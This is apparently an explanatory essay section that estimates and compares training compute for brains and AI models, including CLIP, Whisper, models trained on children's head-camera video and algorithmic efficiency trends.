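
### Compute over a lifetime

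According to a view put forward in 2022, the capability of a brain or an artificial network depends mainly on the total compute it has used while learning:

P = C × T,

where C is now the number of operations in one step and T is the number of steps. A brain learns while it runs, so its P is its ordinary compute multiplied by its age. On this view, some typical figures are:

| System | P (operations) |
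|---|---|
| Honey bee brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Deep Speech 2 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| CLIP, largest vision transformer | 10²¹ |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |

On the same view, CLIP's vision ranks between an owl monkey's and a person's. The figures for CLIP and the monkey are equal, which seems to support this ranking, but they depend on how we count.

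The CLIP figure comes from 400 million pictures, 32 passes over them and about 10¹¹ FLOP per picture:

400 million × 32 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This leaves out the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The AlexNet figure includes it, so the figures in the table are not all counted the same way. AlexNet's forward pass takes about 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and 90 passes over 1.2 million pictures take 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of the figure in the table.

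We can recalculate CLIP's figure from its design. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes 32 passes through the training data at the normal picture size and one more at 336 by 336 pixels. The vision network has about 304 million weights and divides a picture into 256 patches at the normal size and 576 at the larger one. Using each weight once per patch takes 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per picture at the normal size and 3.5 × 10¹¹ at the larger one. The forward computation for all 33 passes takes 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the backward computation raises the total to 6.4 × 10²¹. The smaller network that processes the captions adds perhaps a tenth.

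The training hardware provides a check on both figures. Training took 12 days on 256 V100 chips, which could have done at most about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP in that time. The recalculated figure implies that the chips ran at about a fifth of full speed, which is plausible, while the original figure implies that they ran at only 4% of full speed.

Deep Speech 2's figure also seems plausible. At the minimum of 1.1 × 10⁹ FLOP/s calculated earlier, twenty passes over 12,000 hours of speech would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, including the backward passes. A larger network that takes several steps per letter could account for the rest. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, explains that such reconstructions are common because papers often don't report training compute directly.

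### The monkey and the firing rate

The figure for the owl monkey starts from the human brain. If the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each does 100 operations a second, and learning takes 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years), the total is 10²⁵ operations. An owl monkey's brain has about 1% of a human brain's capacity and matures in a tenth of the time, and its visual cortex is about a tenth of its brain. Multiplying 10²⁵ by these three fractions gives 10²¹ operations.

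The rate of 100 a second is close to the maximum for a synapse, and the average is nearer one. The argument for using the higher rate is that an artificial network calculates every connection at every step, including the inactive ones, so it might need 100 operations for each operation in the brain. This is a guess about how efficiently networks use their operations, and both brain figures are proportional to the rate used.

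| Operations per synapse per second | Owl monkey's visual cortex | Human visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10²³ |
| 1 | 10¹⁹ | 10²² |

Including the backward pass brings CLIP's training compute to 6 times the monkey's figure at the highest rate and 640 times at the lowest, so the two no longer match closely. CLIP's training compute is still below the figure for the human visual cortex at every rate, though at the lowest rate it is more than half that figure.

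The ranking is also weak evidence for the theory. The figures for monkey and human differ by a factor of 1,000, so a large vision model could easily fall between them by chance. Whether CLIP sees better than an owl monkey also depends on the task. CLIP can name objects from thousands of categories, which no monkey can do. But it came last of 20 models on the depth cues described earlier, and an owl monkey has to judge distances well enough to leap between branches at night.

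The human total is an estimate of the brain's ordinary compute multiplied by 30 years, so it isn't an independent measurement of learning. Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in a report for Open Philanthropy on when developers might build AI that transforms the economy. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains that she multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 30 years to get 10²⁴ FLOP, and gave this approach 5% of the weight in her forecast. Multiplying Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 30 years would give 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

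### Spreading a model's training over a childhood

Zarncke makes the comparison in the other direction. In *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, he takes CoAtNet-7's training compute, 2 × 10²³ FLOP, scales it up from V1 to the whole brain by neuron count, and divides by 18 years. He gives the result as 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but his own inputs give about twice as much. Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so

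(86 billion / 280 million) × 2 × 10²³ / (5.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Counting only the 16 hours a day that a person is awake would raise this to 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

The corrected figure is about 13 times Zarncke's estimate from inference compute, 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the brain runs at the lower rate, V1 performs about 1.5 × 10²² operations in 18 years, far fewer than CoAtNet-7's training took. So either V1 learns with much less compute than the model, or the inference estimate is too low. We can't tell which from these figures. The training figure is what the brain would need if it learned as inefficiently as CoAtNet-7, which nobody has shown.

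### Hours of listening

At 16 waking hours a day, a person of 18 has been awake for about

18 × 365 × 16 ≈ 105,000 hours.

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). That is more than six times as long as an 18-year-old has been awake. But 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. That leaves about 438,000 hours of English, or about four times an 18-year-old's waking hours. People also spend much of the day without hearing speech. If they hear it for a quarter of their waking hours, an 18-year-old has heard about 26,000 hours of speech.

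Whisper didn't need most of its training data to transcribe English fairly well. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized versions on random portions of the data and averaged each one's English word error rate over 12 test sets.

| Training audio, all languages (hours) | English WER (%) |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 |

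With about as many hours of speech as our 18-year-old has heard, the model's error rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher than with all the data. The full 680,000 hours is therefore a poor measure of what learning English requires. The last increase in data, by a factor of 12.5, lowered the error rate by only one point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model may have been approaching human accuracy, or that it was too small or had too little training to benefit from more data.

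The variety of the training data seems to matter as well as the quantity. Systems trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, could match a person on similar recordings but made roughly twice as many errors as the person on other kinds of speech. Whisper was trained on data from many sources, and its largest version came much closer to human accuracy across different kinds of speech.

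We can estimate how much compute this learning took. Radford and colleagues went through the collection two to three times, or about 1.7 million hours at the midpoint. The largest Whisper model needs about 9.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each second of speech, and training triples this, so the total is

1.7 million × 3,600 × 9.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Spread over the 105,000 waking hours of a childhood, this is about 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, nearly 50 times what Whisper needs to transcribe speech as it arrives. A model that learned from each waking second once, with a backward pass, would need three times its inference compute. The rest of the difference arises because Whisper processed more hours of audio in training than a child spends awake.

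Children also learn from a different kind of data than Whisper, which trains on recordings paired with transcripts. A child has no transcripts, but can see what people are talking about, ask questions and hear the answers.

Vision shows a similar difference. At ten pictures a second, a person takes in about 3.8 billion pictures by age 18, while CLIP processed 12.8 billion in its 32 main training passes. The person's pictures are much more repetitive, since most show the same few rooms and faces from slightly different positions.

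### Learning from a child's view

Researchers can reduce this difference by training models on what a child sees. SAYCam contains 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three children between 6 and 31 months old. An early experiment, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), showed that a network could learn useful visual categories from such video without labels.

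In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained separate models on 137 to 194 hours of video from each child. They froze the models and used simple readouts to test them on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and outlining objects. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on ImageNet, also without labels. The models trained on one child's video averaged 65–70% of the ImageNet model's score, about the same as a model trained on a tenth of ImageNet. An untrained network scored 19%.

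The models grouped dogs, birds, vehicles and food into separate clusters without being trained on any labels. A simple readout trained only to name objects could also indicate roughly where they were. But the models attended more to backgrounds than the ImageNet model, and separated objects from them poorly. Orhan and Lake also trained models to fill in the lower half of a picture. These usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but didn't produce convincing legs for a dog.

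Together, the three children's recordings amount to about 40 days of waking experience. A five-year-old has been awake for about 22,000 hours, over 100 times as long as any one child's recordings. Children of four or five can outperform strong vision models on difficult object recognition, but given this difference in experience, the comparison doesn't show that the models learn less from each hour. Orhan and Lake don't know how much another hundredfold increase in data would help.

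Children also learn from events in the order they happen. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) points out that most models of this kind go through shuffled recordings many times. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Yang and Ren in which models went through the video only once, in order, storing a small part of it for reuse, and did nearly as well as models with ordinary training. Other models have learned the meanings of some words from what the child saw and heard at the same time.

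A newer model needs less help after training. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 children. The network receives one frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Since the first frame shows what things look like, the patches from the second mainly provide information about how things have moved.

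Aw and colleagues then use fixed procedures to get other information from the network, without training a readout on labelled examples. A program finds an object's outline by moving one patch of the object slightly in the input and checking which other parts of the predicted picture move with it. The program estimates depth by matching points between pictures from two viewpoints, as the brain does with the images from the two eyes.

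The network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human labels, though not as well as the best one. On short clips of a hand moving objects, it scored close to 100% on most types of event, but this test is lenient because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks, even when the network went through the video only once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within each day.

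With only two frames, the network can't track a ball that rolls behind a sofa, and Aw and colleagues didn't test it on hidden objects. It also doesn't learn what things are called.

Learning from little data doesn't mean using little compute. The smaller version has 170 million weights, and each pair of frames gives it at least 1,126 visible patches. One prediction therefore takes at least

170 million × 2 × 1,126 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP,

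about 190 times what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify a picture, and getting depth or an outline requires further steps. Whether this is expensive for what the model does is hard to say, because EfficientNet-B2 can't do these tasks.

### What evolution supplies

Evolution has determined the eye's structure, the main pathways and the rules by which synapses change, so a newborn's brain is not like an untrained network with random weights. Aw and colleagues suggest that something like their fixed procedures could also be innate, while the network's knowledge of how things look and move comes from experience.

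The genome limits how much detail evolution can supply. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. Storing even one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 17,000 times that many. The genome therefore can't list the strength of every connection, but a short rule in it can still shape millions of them.

Some of these inherited features make learning easier. *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2025) made head-camera video less distinct away from the centre, as human vision is. Models trained on it learned better representations of objects, apparently because the objects took up more of the picture and the models balanced central and surrounding detail better. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) changed the training images in stages that follow the development of infants' sight,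 to make models more robust to corrupted images.

Whether we should count the compute used by evolution depends on what we count for the model. CLIP's 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP covers one successful training run, but not the earlier experiments or the decades of research that produced its design. If we compare that run with one person's lifetime, we should leave out evolution too. To estimate the total compute needed to invent vision from nothing, we have to include both evolution and the research. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search, though, because they can study animals and copy some of its results, such as the fovea.

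### Getting the same accuracy for less

Training compute also depends on when developers train the model. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The required compute halved about every 16 months.

This is a problem for the theory that capability follows P. AlexNet's figure of 5 × 10¹⁷ is five times the honey bee's. Dividing it by 44 gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for an equally accurate classifier, which is about a ninth of the honey bee's figure. The theory could be limited to systems that learn about equally efficiently, but then we would need to know how efficient a brain is compared with a network of a particular year, and P doesn't measure that.

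Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, later estimated faster progress. They used a statistical model of ImageNet results to separate the effects of better methods, more compute and more data. They estimated that better methods halve the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This rate is very uncertain. Over seven years, a nine-month halving time would reduce the compute needed about 650-fold, while the ends of the interval would give reductions of about tenfold and two-million-fold.

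Erdil and Besiroglu also found that the improvements mostly let researchers use less compute, not less data. These improvements may therefore do little to close the gap in experience between models and children.

Some savings come from better balancing a model's size against its training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that this cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to four, at the scale of the leading language models of the time.

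Developers have mostly used such savings to build better models. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that the training compute of record-setting models doubled about every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022. Although the brain hasn't changed, a brain estimate based on each year's largest model may therefore rise, while one based on a fixed level of accuracy falls.

Inference compute has fallen too, not just training compute. EfficientNet-B2, from 2019, matches or beats the 2015 classifier ResNet-152 on ImageNet with about a tenth of the operations per picture. Compute also depends on the kind of model. CLIP's top five guesses include the correct label for 95% of ImageNet pictures, about the same as EfficientNet-B2's, but CLIP needs well over 100 times as many operations. It can also recognise categories that aren't on ImageNet's list, so the extra compute isn't necessarily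 wasted.

The effect of more efficient models on "the compute needed" depends on which of the three meanings we use. If any method will do, a more efficient model lowers the amount we know is enough. Drexler's fraction of 0.1% of the brain gives a whole-brain estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s from ResNet-152 and 10¹³ FLOP/s from EfficientNet-B2. If that fraction is right, both estimates are compatible with the same true minimum. For the same task and accuracy, an older estimate of this kind is therefore more likely than a newer one to be too high.

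If the method has to be brain-like, a more efficient classifier changes the compute estimate only if it also works more like the brain. New evidence about which details of neurons matter could raise or lower the estimate. For example, if one filter and threshold per ganglion cell were enough to model the retina, the estimate would fall regardless of how efficient image classifiers were.

If we mean a system that engineers could realistically find and train, the compute needed falls as methods improve. We also have to count the experiments needed to find a design, and the data. *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, explains that she first estimates the training compute needed with current methods and then adjusts it for future progress. Suppose training such a system takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If the compute needed halves every nine months, training would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP three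 years from now. At Erdil and Besiroglu's slowest rate of progress it would take about 4 × 10²³, and at their fastest about 2 × 10²¹. Their trend comes from models that name objects in photographs, so it may not hold for a system that also has to follow hidden objects or pick one voice out of a crowd.
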